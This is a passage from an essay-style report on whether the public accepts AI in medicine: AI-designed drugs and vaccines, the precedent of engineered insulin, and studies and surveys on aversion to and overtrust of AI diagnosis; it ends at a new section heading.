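Eriksson and colleagues predicted each use's average rating from its five descriptions, using a formula fitted to the other 99 uses. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%, so unnaturalness, dishonesty and accountability improve the predictions considerably. The fit may be partly due to people ticking bad descriptions for uses they already disliked. When the researchers corrected for that by giving equal weight to people who accepted and rejected each use, the share fell to 46.6%.

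These results are compatible with a single moral attitude to AI, because the single factor concerns which people object and the five descriptions concern which uses they object to. A person who dislikes AI more than her neighbor does can still, like her neighbor, rank drug discovery far above robot surgery.

### An opponent sees conclusive proof

Suppose a man thinks a robot should never operate without a doctor present. He then sees proof, which he fully believes, that the robot's patients die half as often as a surgeon's and suffer no new kind of harm.

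If his opposition is absolute in the sense Scott and colleagues describe, he will still want the robot banned. He may stop citing safety and say instead that a machine should not cut into a person. If Gray and Schein are right, his opposition will fade as he comes to see the robot as less harmful, unless he sees some other harm, such as surgeons losing their skills. Royzman's findings suggest he would probably welcome the robot, because he opposed it as dangerous and useless and now knows it is neither.

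Eriksson's data give a number. For uses by organizations, the fitted formula is:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × less accountable

Each term is the share of people who ticked that description. For robot surgery, the formula gives 2.0, close to the actual 1.9. If proof persuaded everyone that the surgery was beneficial and risk-free, and changed nothing else, the formula would give 4.3, just above the neutral point of 4. The remaining reluctance comes mostly from the 63% who call the surgery unnatural. This estimate is rough, because the formula is based on comparisons between different uses of AI and may not describe what happens when people change their minds about one of them.

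No real evidence convinces everyone, and all these theories predict that the man will go on objecting if he doubts it. A hospital that saw him refuse would not know whether he objected on principle or just didn't believe the trial. Researchers could find out by asking patients whether they believe the evidence before asking whether they still object.

A hospital should respond differently to doubters and to moral opponents. A doubter might change his mind if a source he trusts repeats the result, but someone who objects on principle needs the option of a human surgeon. That option also limits the damage from moral opposition, because each patient's refusal then affects only his own operation. Moral opponents of IVF could not stop it where couples chose for themselves, but they did in Costa Rica, where a court banned it for everyone.

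## Medicines and vaccines designed with AI

A patient who objects to a robot surgeon knows that the surgeon is a robot, but patients could take an AI-derived pill without ever thinking about AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), last checked on November 18, lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval, so the public has not yet had a chance to accept or reject one.

The closest thing to an exception is baricitinib, an arthritis pill. In early 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19 and identified baricitinib. The FDA approved it for hospitalized COVID-19 patients in 2022. Few people publicly objected to AI's role, at a time when many objected to COVID-19 vaccines. But AI only suggested a new use for an existing drug, and very sick hospital patients rarely ask where the idea for a treatment came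 from.

### Where AI enters drug development

Developers usually begin by choosing a target, a molecule in the body that a drug could block or activate. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that scars the lungs. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* describes how the researchers trained AI models on biological data from patients with lung fibrosis and on text such as scientific reports and trial results. They narrowed the candidates to new target proteins that a small molecule could plausibly block, and chose TNIK, an enzyme that passes on signals that cause scarring.

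Once researchers knew the shape of the pocket in TNIK where a drug could bind, an AI system generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with a specific amino acid there, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The design also included a water-avoiding group to fill the deeper part of the pocket.

A molecule that fits its target can still fail because the body destroys it too quickly or because it also blocks other proteins. Developers therefore try to predict how it will behave before they give it to anyone. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, a researcher describes combining measurements of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that blocks an immune enzyme called TYK2, with models of how the body absorbs and clears it. The models predicted that zasocitinib would block about 91% of TYK2 activity over a day, compared with 24% for deucravacitinib, an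 approved pill with the same target.

Designing a drug with AI does not replace testing it in people. Phase I trials check safety in a few dozen volunteers, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing drug in hundreds or thousands of patients. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, rentosertib went through an ordinary Phase I trial in 78 healthy people, after it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing the molecule.

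### A disputed label

There is no agreed standard for how much AI it takes to make a drug "AI-discovered." Rentosertib fits the label well, since AI found its target and generated the molecule. Zasocitinib fits it less well because its target was already known, and Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, assessed more than 13,000 compounds with both machine learning and physics-based simulations of how molecules bind. Experts interviewed by Dermatology Times called the design AI-assisted, and AIAIAI.FYI quotes Nimbus's head of research saying that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use."

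Companies can also make AI's contribution look larger than it was. In an early demonstration, Insilico used AI to design molecules that block another enzyme, DDR1. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, critics objected that the system relied heavily on what chemists already knew about the target, and that the advertised timeline left out the time spent building the model.

The label "AI-designed" is also applied inconsistently to vaccines. The subheading of Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026) describes a University of Cambridge coronavirus vaccine as "designed entirely by AI", but the text applies the phrase only to the vaccine's key component. Newspapers had already described an influenza vaccine as the "first AI-developed vaccine" in 2019. Whether a patient is refusing an "AI medicine" may therefore depend on how the headline she read described it.

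### What the trials have found so far

| Product | For | AI's part | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Plaque psoriasis | Helped choose a molecule for a known target | FDA decision due in mid-March 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Found the target and generated the molecule | Phase III, about 320 patients in China |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody against a known target | Two Phase III trials of 786 people each |
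| Cambridge vaccine (pEVAC-PS) | Coronaviruses related to SARS | Designed the component that triggers immunity | Phase I complete; Phase II next |

The date for zasocitinib comes from pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Takeda, the Japanese company that now owns the drug, tested it in two randomized trials with 693 and 1,108 participants, according to Dermatology Times. About 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. In a separate trial, 36.5% of patients had completely clear skin on zasocitinib and 13.9% on deucravacitinib, an older drug (Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*). Takeda reports side effects or other new health problems in 62.1% of patients on zasocitinib and 46.9% of those on placebo, and serious ones in 3.0% and under 1%, respectively. Patients could decline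 the drug for ordinary reasons such as these.

There is much less evidence for rentosertib. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in the drug's Phase IIa trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 milliliters more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 milliliters less. The difference is promising for a disease that normally only gets worse, but the trial had only 71 people, split among four groups of about 18. The Phase III trial lasts a year, and AIAIAI.FYI gives October 2029 as the estimated date of its main results.

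The Cambridge vaccine is the furthest from use. Its designers used machine learning on the genetic sequences of a family of coronaviruses to produce one antigen, the part of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognize. They gave the vaccine to 39 healthy volunteers as DNA, using a fine jet of fluid instead of a needle, and reported no significant side effects (Cambridge Enterprise's *A new era of universal vaccine design*). Lutton (2026) reports in *Researchers test single vaccine built to prevent future coronavirus pandemics* that immune responses were modest at doses from 0.2 to 1.2 milligrams. A trial this small can't show whether the vaccine prevents disease, and according to Gavi, nobody knows how long any protection would last.

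Most drugs that enter trials fail. By rough FDA figures, about 70% get through Phase I, a third of those get through Phase II, and 25% to 30% of those get through Phase III, which leaves 6 or 7 in 100. AI-derived drugs have done better than others in Phase I, but that advantage may not last (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). A drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI has already failed in an early trial. For any one of these products, failure in trials is a much bigger threat to its benefits than public refusal.

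### An experiment on an imaginary vaccine

The most direct evidence on attitudes comes from Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance in the US and UK in the Early Phase*. In April 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine existed, they showed 572 American and British adults a news-style story about a vaccine entering trials. In one version, human researchers had developed the vaccine alone. In another, they had worked with an AI program. In a third, the program had found the best compound and people had only synthesized it. Participants then rated from −1 to 1 how willing they would be to vaccinate themselves, their children and their elders.

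AI's role made no statistically significant difference. If it had no effect, chance alone would produce gaps as large as those observed about one time in ten. The story's description of the vaccine mattered more. In a second round, people who read that the vaccine was highly effective raised their willingness by 0.16 more than people who read a neutral story. Even a story that mentioned mild side effects raised willingness by 0.10 more than the neutral one, perhaps because it also called the vaccine the most effective way to fight the virus.

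This result is useful, but a single experiment is limited evidence. Lima and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect an effect that explained about 3% of the variation in answers, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. A small effect would hardly matter for a psoriasis pill, but it could matter for a vaccine against a disease as contagious as measles. Participants also had nothing at stake, and they answered before ChatGPT existed and before COVID-19 vaccines became a political cause.

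The survey by Eriksson and colleagues had a similar result, with Americans finding AI drug discovery far more acceptable than AI medical advice. Neither study offered participants an actual medicine, and few experiments have tested whether people would take one designed with AI.

### Insulin from engineered bacteria

Insulin may be a better guide, because people had the chance to refuse a new form of it. Until the 1980s, people with diabetes injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. It kept them alive, but it differs slightly from human insulin and caused allergic reactions in some patients. Manufacturers also worried that slaughterhouses could not supply enough pancreases as diabetes became more common.

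In 1978 scientists at the California start-up Genentech and the City of Hope hospital made human insulin in bacteria. They built DNA with the instructions for the two chains of the insulin molecule, inserted it into *E. coli*, grew the bacteria, and then joined the chains. This way of moving genes between species, known as recombinant DNA technology, is also the basis of GM crops.

Many people found the technique frightening. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some of these experiments, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the research for several months. A rival team from Harvard, which wanted to use the natural human gene, had to work at Porton Down, a British military research site, to satisfy the safety rules. Genentech avoided the strictest American rules because its chemists made their DNA from scratch.

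The drug company Eli Lilly took over development and tested the insulin in volunteers and patients. The FDA approved it in October 1982, about five months after Lilly applied. Sales were slow at first because the new insulin cost more and most patients were doing well on the old one. Engineered insulin still became standard, and American production of pig insulin for people ended in the mid-2000s.

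In the late 1980s, some patients who had switched from animal to engineered human insulin objected, reporting that they no longer felt the warning signs of low blood sugar, which can be dangerous. Trials did not confirm a general difference, and a later Cochrane review found no clinically relevant difference between the two. A British charity, the Insulin Dependent Diabetes Trust, campaigned to keep animal insulin available to patients who wanted it, but did not call for a ban on engineered insulin.

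Germany came closest to rejecting insulin made with engineered bacteria. The chemical company Hoechst wanted to make it in Frankfurt, but local opponents and the Green Party fought the factory. A court halted the project in 1989 because no law covered such factories, and production started only in 1998. Meanwhile, German patients could still inject engineered insulin made elsewhere.

### Why insulin and not soybeans?

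Insulin's success has several plausible explanations. Patients could see that it worked, a doctor prescribed it, and the engineered organisms stayed inside steel tanks. Campaigners also had no wider grievance to connect it to, whereas GM crops drew in people who were worried about seed patents, industrial farming and American trade. Because all four explanations apply to insulin, telling them apart requires looking at other products of genetic technology.

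| Product | User could see the gain | Came through a clinician | Made in closed facilities | Wider grievance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Routine |
| Cheese enzyme | No | No | Yes | Little | Routine |
| Cow growth hormone | No | No | Yes | Yes | Banned in the EU and Canada |
| GM food, Europe | No | No | No | Yes | Shops dropped it |
| mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, US | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most people took one; lasting opposition |

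The cheese enzyme, chymosin, curdles milk. Cheesemakers used to get it from calves' stomachs, but since 1990 they have increasingly switched to a version made by engineered microbes, which now goes into most cheese made in the United States. The growth hormone, also made by engineered bacteria in tanks, makes cows give more milk. The FDA approved it in 1993, but small dairy farmers feared a milk surplus and others objected to its effects on cows. In 2008 Walmart stopped using milk from treated herds in its own brand.

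Closed production can't explain why the public accepted insulin, because the hormone was also made that way and still met resistance. A clinician's involvement doesn't explain much either, since people accepted the enzyme without it, while many resisted the mRNA vaccines even though clinicians were involved. A visible benefit doesn't seem necessary, because cheese eaters accepted the enzyme without noticing any. This qualifies my earlier conclusion that a visible benefit is the best-supported predictor of acceptance. A product may also be accepted if nobody has a reason to oppose it.

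The grievance column fits all five cases, but I filled it in knowing the outcomes, and any product that people fight over will seem in hindsight to have had a grievance attached. Some grievances were known in advance, though, such as that of dairy farmers, who were campaigning against the hormone years before the FDA approved it. The mRNA case is also hard to interpret because vaccine mandates could have provoked opposition to any COVID-19 vaccine, however it was made.

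Patients noticed that genetically engineered insulin controlled their blood sugar, as pig insulin had. Genetic engineering mostly solved the manufacturer's supply problem. Patients taking zasocitinib would likewise see their skin clear but not the simulations that led to the molecule. Rentosertib, if it works, would be the only drug of its kind for people with few other options. I expect patients to treat both drugs much as they treated engineered insulin.

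The Cambridge vaccine looks more vulnerable to public rejection. Healthy people would take it against a virus that may never reach them, governments would probably promote it, and it combines coronavirus, DNA and AI. Lima and colleagues worried that someone might start a rumor such as "this vaccine will turn you into AI."

### Would telling patients matter?

Drug labels do not normally explain how chemists found a molecule, and whether the law should require this for AI is a separate dispute. Whatever the law requires, companies would be unwise to stay quiet about using AI. They advertise it to investors, and reporters will probably call zasocitinib the first AI drug even if Nimbus objects. A patient who learns about the AI only after months of treatment could feel deceived, and Scott and colleagues suspected that apparent deception added to people's disgust at GM food.

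The participants in Lima did know, and it made no detectable difference, but nobody was campaigning to influence them. In the Iowa pork auctions, people accepted irradiated meat well enough until they read a hostile account of it.

Several groups could organize opposition to medicines and vaccines designed with AI. Vaccine opponents already have an audience and could add AI to their existing arguments. Privacy campaigners could object to companies training models on patients' data without clear consent, as they objected to care.data. People who condemn AI in general might join them. Accidents would strengthen all of their arguments. When Lima and colleagues asked whom to punish for a vaccine's side effects, participants assigned the most punishment to the government and the company that developed the AI.

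Campaigners would probably find insurers harder to pressure than the supermarkets that dropped GM ingredients. If an insurer replaced zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, about 23 more patients in every 100 would not have completely clear skin at 16 weeks. Pressure could still work against a drug that is barely better than its rivals.

If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, its sales will be weak evidence of whether patients accept or reject medicines designed with AI. Deucravacitinib sold only $291 million worldwide last year, far below its maker's hopes, for reasons unrelated to AI, and zasocitinib could sell slowly for similar reasons. A clearer sign of aversion would be patients asking for the weaker drug after hearing that chemists used AI to find the stronger one.

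## AI diagnosis and advice: what people say and what they do

A patient can take zasocitinib without knowing how chemists found it, but anyone who asks a chatbot about chest pain knows that the answer comes from a machine. Perhaps for that reason, researchers have studied attitudes to AI advice far more than attitudes to AI-derived drugs. Many look for AI aversion, a preference for a human over an AI that performs as well or better. The opposite preference is called AI appreciation. It is sensible for a patient to avoid an AI that performs worse than a doctor, so the evidence on performance has to come first.

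### How well AI diagnoses

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model imitates a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checks for errors.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test worked in an earlier version of the study. The researchers reduced 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine to openings of two or three sentences, such as a woman of 29 with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils. MAI-DxO or a human doctor could then ask questions and order tests before committing to a diagnosis. A second model held the case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it. It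 invented results for tests that the original doctors had never run, making them fit the rest of the case. A third model graded the diagnosis and counted it as correct if any mistake in it would hardly have changed the treatment.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians using textbooks and online references. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Physicians without references scored 22% on the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*.

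Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticized the earlier version of the study as artificial because it denied physicians their usual references and colleagues. References did help, raising the physicians' score by 14 percentage points, but that closed less than a quarter of the gap. The physicians also worked alone and were generalists, whereas a real patient with a hard-to-diagnose illness would usually see specialists.

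Simulated cases leave out the hardest part of many consultations, which is getting the story from the patient. The model that held the case file answered in tidy clinical language, while real patients forget symptoms, misjudge which ones matter and hide the embarrassing ones. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong. When language models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one only about a third of the time, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

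The journal also picks instructive cases, so nearly every patient in the hard set had a notable disease. These cases can't show how often an AI would wrongly alarm a healthy person with a cough. The simulations didn't include treatment, so nobody knows whether using MAI-DxO would have made the patients healthier. Microsoft plans to test the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has not given a start date.

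Other research from 2026 found similar results. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that o1, an older OpenAI model, consistently outperformed physicians on hard reasoning tasks, including real emergency department cases. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model had only given second opinions and had not managed patients in real time. A Harvard study covered in HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) found that models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diseases a doctor should consider first. That weakness matters most to someone at home, who has no test results yet.

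AI diagnosis could therefore benefit patients greatly, but none of these studies shows that patients do better by following it, so people who decline it today are turning down a promising but unproven technology.

### The worry about being treated as average

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on refusal. Participants were less likely to use a health service when a computer provided it than when a person did, and they would pay less for it.

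Longoni and colleagues explain this resistance by "uniqueness neglect", people's worry that a machine will ignore what is particular to them. They found that people who saw themselves as more unusual than others resisted more. Resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when participants were considering care for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

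The worry has some basis, because an AI can do badly on the kinds of patients who were rare in its training data. Doctors have the same problem with diseases they seldom see, but patients seem to blame them less for it.

Three of the experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery, led to a dispute. Participants compared a human provider with a second provider, either another human or a computer, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. When the human and the computer performed equally well, people were indifferent or leaned toward the human. When the computer performed better, people preferred it, with average ratings between 4.6 and 6.0. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) concluded that patients accept AI as long as it outperforms the human, and accused Longoni and colleagues of overstating the resistance.

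Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They argued that patients see being a machine as a drawback but weigh it against accuracy and price, so they can still prefer a machine that is good enough. The data fit both accounts, because people preferred a better computer to a worse human, but by a smaller margin than they preferred a better human to a worse one.

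One of the experiments lets us estimate how much being a machine counts against a provider. Participants chose among three providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60), and the researchers calculated how much each feature contributed to a provider's appeal. Being a machine lowered appeal by 29.8 points, and accuracy raised it by 26.5. An AI would have to be roughly three to seven percentage points more accurate than a human to be equally attractive, depending on whether the accuracy figure covers a single step of three percentage points or the whole range.

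MAI-DxO led by 33 percentage points on the emergency cases. If patients believed that figure and weighed it as Longoni's participants did, nearly all would choose the machine. But real patients rarely see accuracy rates side by side, and they may not believe the ones they see.

Participants' preferences also varied widely. If they followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants would have chosen the machine at the same accuracy and price.

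### The same advice under different labels

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) kept the quality of the advice constant by showing 2,280 participants across two experiments identical medical advice, attributed to an AI, a human physician, or a physician working with an AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought an AI had been involved, and they were less willing to follow it. This was true even when a physician had supposedly worked on it too, which is hard to reconcile with Longoni's finding that resistance disappears when AI has a supporting role.

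In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, Chen and Cui also found that a human in charge was not enough. In June 2024 they asked 1,762 American adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M," a doctor of average experience. Participants rated how likely they would be to seek the doctor's help, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

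| What participants read about Doctor M | Intention to seek help |
|---|---|
| Does not use AI at all | 0.63 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.50 |
| Uses AI to a moderate extent | 0.34 |
| Uses AI extensively | 0.30 |

Neighboring answers on the original five-point scale were 0.25 apart, so a doctor's moderate use of AI lowered ratings by about two-thirds of the distance between neighboring answers, compared with no mention of AI. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats and for young and old people, but smaller among people who often used AI themselves.

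The first row of the table suggests that a clinic could attract patients by advertising that its doctors do not use AI, much as food companies advertise products without GM ingredients. But participants had no reason to think the AI helped Doctor M, and the description gave ChatGPT as the example. Many may have pictured a doctor typing their symptoms into a chatbot instead of thinking through the case. Participants might have responded differently to a description of software that catches tumors the doctor missed.

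The combination of doctor and AI can also look more popular than it is when a survey compares it only with AI alone. Chen and Cui cite a survey in which 47.7% of respondents accepted AI-assisted neurosurgery and only 17.7% accepted fully automated neurosurgery. Such surveys show that people prefer supervised AI to unsupervised AI, but not that they like supervised AI as much as a surgeon without AI.

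### Two meta-analyses

Two research teams tried to summarize this literature in 2025. Both report Cohen's d, the difference between two average responses divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual responses vary. Here a negative d means that people favored the human. If we pick one person who rated a human and another who rated an AI, the first will have given the higher rating about 56% of the time at a d of −0.2 and about 69% of the time at −0.7. Chen and Cui's result works out to roughly −1, which corresponds to about 76%.

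Xin Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). They argued that people prefer AI for a decision only if it seems more capable than a human and the decision doesn't seem to require treating them as individuals. The supplement to their paper, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, reports a version of the analysis that split the decisions at the median on each of these two judgments.

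| AI seems more capable | Individual treatment seems necessary | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | +0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.36 |
| No | Yes | −0.40 |
| No | No | −0.70 |

The signs match the theory. The last row is a little odd, since aversion was strongest where individual treatment seemed unnecessary, but most of that comes from eight outliers. Without them, the figure is −0.47.

Medical diagnosis presumably belongs in one of the table's two middle rows. The table compares different kinds of decisions, so the small change in d between those rows, from −0.40 to −0.36, doesn't show how much improving AI would reduce aversion to it. Longoni's experiments are better evidence of that because they varied the accuracy of the same service, and people switched to the better machine.

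Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025, *Not all AI is created equal*) analyzed 440 effects from 76,142 participants over two decades and found an average aversion to AI of d = −0.21. Aversion had weakened over time, particularly in judgments of the AI's competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in studies with more realistic settings, so Zehnle and colleagues suspect that much of the resistance is an artifact of how researchers study it.

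Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, but Qin and colleagues found that people liked AI better when it had one. Different mixes of studies could explain the disagreement, since a robot waiter and a robot surgeon both count as "embodied." Qin's team also found less appreciation for AI in studies that measured what people did than in studies that measured attitudes, which seems to conflict with Zehnle's finding that realism reduces aversion. The two findings may both be right, because a choice in a laboratory game counts as behavior without being realistic.

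Timing probably matters too. Every article on Qin's list dates from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation. Zehnle's collection includes later work, so it is the better guide to current attitudes in general.

Average aversion to AI across all subjects is near zero, but I would not expect it to be that low for medical AI. The average includes areas such as business and management, where people minded AI less, and in 2024 Chen and Cui found a large aversion to AI in a doctor's office.

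### What Americans and British patients say

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare, for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*).

People were much more evenly divided on the likely results. Some 37% expected AI to improve health outcomes, 36% expected it to worsen them, and 26% expected little difference. Many people are therefore uncomfortable with AI even though they don't expect it to harm patients. About half also thought AI would worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, which may explain some of the discomfort.

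The overall split has hardly changed since 2022, but the age groups have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who expect AI to make health outcomes worse rose from 29% to 45%. Among those 65 and older, the share who expect better outcomes rose by eight points to 42%. Young Americans have also become warier of AI in general, partly because they fear for their jobs, and their answers about medicine may reflect that. These figures give little reason to expect acceptance to grow as younger generations replace older ones.

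Opinions differ even more by income, with 55% of upper-income adults expecting AI to improve outcomes, compared with a quarter of lower-income adults. Poorer patients often have the most trouble getting to a doctor and could gain the most from cheap advice, but they would benefit least if this gap in attitudes became a gap in use.

Acceptance of AI also depends on the task. Pew found that 78% were open to AI translating for patients, with or without human review, but only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims on its own. Nearly half wanted no AI involvement in those decisions.

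Patients waiting for a scan gave more favorable answers. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (Maclean, Aniq and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 162 outpatients at a London hospital group between September 2023 and January 2024. Of these, 78% thought AI would be useful in healthcare and 64% thought doctors and hospitals should use it. About half did not trust a computer to make medical decisions, and 71% wanted doctors to remain responsible for decisions that involve AI. Yet 48% thought AI should check doctors' judgment, compared with 20% who did not.

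Some of these questions were worded so that almost anyone would probably agree. For example, 93% agreed that it was important "to be treated as a person and not a number." The sample was also small, and people too ill for the questionnaire did not take part.

### What people do

The same Pew survey also asked about chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that people used them to diagnose themselves and to learn more about lab results and treatments, among other things. Nearly all of these users found the information helpful. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. This is OpenAI's own count and includes questions about diet and exercise, but even a tenth of it would be a lot of people for a technology that most Americans say makes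 them uncomfortable in medicine.

The survey by Eriksson and colleagues found a similar contradiction. People disapproved of medical advice from AI alone but reported a fair amount of experience with it. One possible explanation is that the users and the objectors are partly different people. Another is that someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight is comparing it with a search engine or with waiting until Monday, while the survey question brings to mind a doctor who hands over part of the job. People may also like AI better when they are the ones using it. Longoni and colleagues suggested that many patients may prefer a machine for conditions that carry a stigma, such as sexually transmitted diseases.

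A person may find a chatbot's answer helpful until they learn it was wrong, for example if it described a dangerous lump as harmless.

A large public hospital in western China used both pharmacists and robots to mix drugs for intravenous drips. Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust*, asked 200 patients there which they would choose. They explained that the patients would not meet whoever or whatever mixed the drugs, that neither option cost anything, and that the two performed about equally well. Of the 200 patients, 187 (93.5%) chose pharmacists.

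This is the most lopsided result in the literature, and uniqueness neglect can't easily explain it, because mixing a prescribed drip requires no knowledge of the patient's character. Gong and colleagues found a different reason in follow-up experiments. Participants thought they understood a pharmacist's preparation of a drip better than a robot's, but a short quiz showed they knew equally little about both. An explanation given as part of informed consent increased trust in the robots.

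The patients also gave up nothing by choosing a person, because they had heard that the options were equal and knew they were taking part in a survey. So even a faint preference for people was enough to decide the choice. According to the same paper, a robot system checks each prescription twice instead of once and leaves behind about 1% of the drug instead of 5%. The patients did not hear about these advantages before they chose, and more of them might have picked the robot if they had.

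Women in the United States have faced the opposite choice, in which they pay extra for AI that promises a benefit. RadNet, a large American chain of imaging centers, offered women having a screening mammogram an additional AI review for about $40, which they had to pay themselves. Roughly a third bought it. Women at higher risk of breast cancer were more likely to do so, which means the buyers were not typical, and a radiologist still read every scan. Unlike bidders in the Iowa pork auctions, the women were not given an unfavorable account of the technology. But those who paid for the AI review were not averse to it, and those who declined may have objected only to the price.

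In a clinic study published in 2026, about 100 people with an upcoming primary care appointment at Beth Israel Deaconess first described their symptoms in a text conversation with AMIE, a diagnostic AI developed by Google. A physician watched each conversation and could stop it if it became unsafe, but never had to. Patients' attitudes toward AI improved after the conversation. Everyone had volunteered to talk to an AI, so the study probably missed the people most opposed to it. Each patient also saw a doctor afterward. The study is some evidence that experience with AI reduces aversion to it, which fits Chen and Cui's finding about frequent users, but it doesn't show that reluctant patients would react the same way.

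What people stood to gain explains these choices better than how comfortable they say they are. The Chinese patients gained nothing by choosing the robot and avoided it. The American women hoped to catch a cancer early, and many paid. Chatbot users get a free answer within seconds, and they don't need a supermarket chain or town council to approve the technology first. In these respects, AI advice is more like IVF, which spread through the choices of people who wanted it, than like GM food. Three such different cases can't establish a rule, but like the older cases, they suggest that a visible benefit is important.

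Patients notice no difference, however, when AI works out of their sight, as with software that reads hospital scans, so they have no gain to weigh against their discomfort when a survey or campaign brings the subject up.

### Trusting AI too much

Besides refusing good advice, people can make the mistake of accepting bad advice, which those who study only AI aversion can easily overlook. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues at MIT showed 300 people answers to medical questions without saying where they came from. Doctors had written some of the answers and an AI had written the rest, which the researchers divided into accurate and inaccurate. Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the AI's. They rated even the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors', and said they would be quite likely to follow them.

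Reis and colleagues found that people trust AI medical advice too little, and Shekar and colleagues found that they trust it too much. The two results are compatible because a label that mentions AI makes people more suspicious, while fluent and confident writing makes them less so. Chatbot users encounter both at once, and Pew's finding that nearly all of them are satisfied suggests that the writing usually has the stronger effect. A warning label might reduce reliance on wrong answers, but it would probably also reduce reliance on right ones, since readers cannot tell which are which.

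Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when its suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from about 82% to 46%. Most patients want a human to make the final decision because they expect the human to catch the machine's mistakes, but in this experiment even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of them. Real scans come with more context, however, and few hospitals would keep software that was wrong this often.

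The harm from overtrust, like the harm from aversion, depends on the alternative. If the scores from Microsoft's emergency cases held in real life, a patient who always accepted MAI-DxO's diagnosis would be misdiagnosed 20% of the time, compared with 53% for one who always accepted a generalist's. Always trusting MAI-DxO would then be the better policy, unless its mistakes were more dangerous. With a weaker chatbot, or a patient who describes the symptoms badly, the generalist could easily be the better choice.

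Overtrust could also lead to rejection later, as it did in the Philippines, where harm from Dengvaxia made many people distrust other vaccines. A popular health chatbot that harmed some users could similarly damage the reputation of better systems, including software that reads scans and has little in common with a chatbot except being called AI.

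## Whether AI medicine faces a legitimacy barrier

A patient can accept that an AI reads scans better than a radiologist and still resent a hospital that used it on her scans without telling her. Higher accuracy won't remove that complaint, which is about legitimacy, meaning whether the people who introduced the technology had the right to do so and did it fairly.

### Four questions

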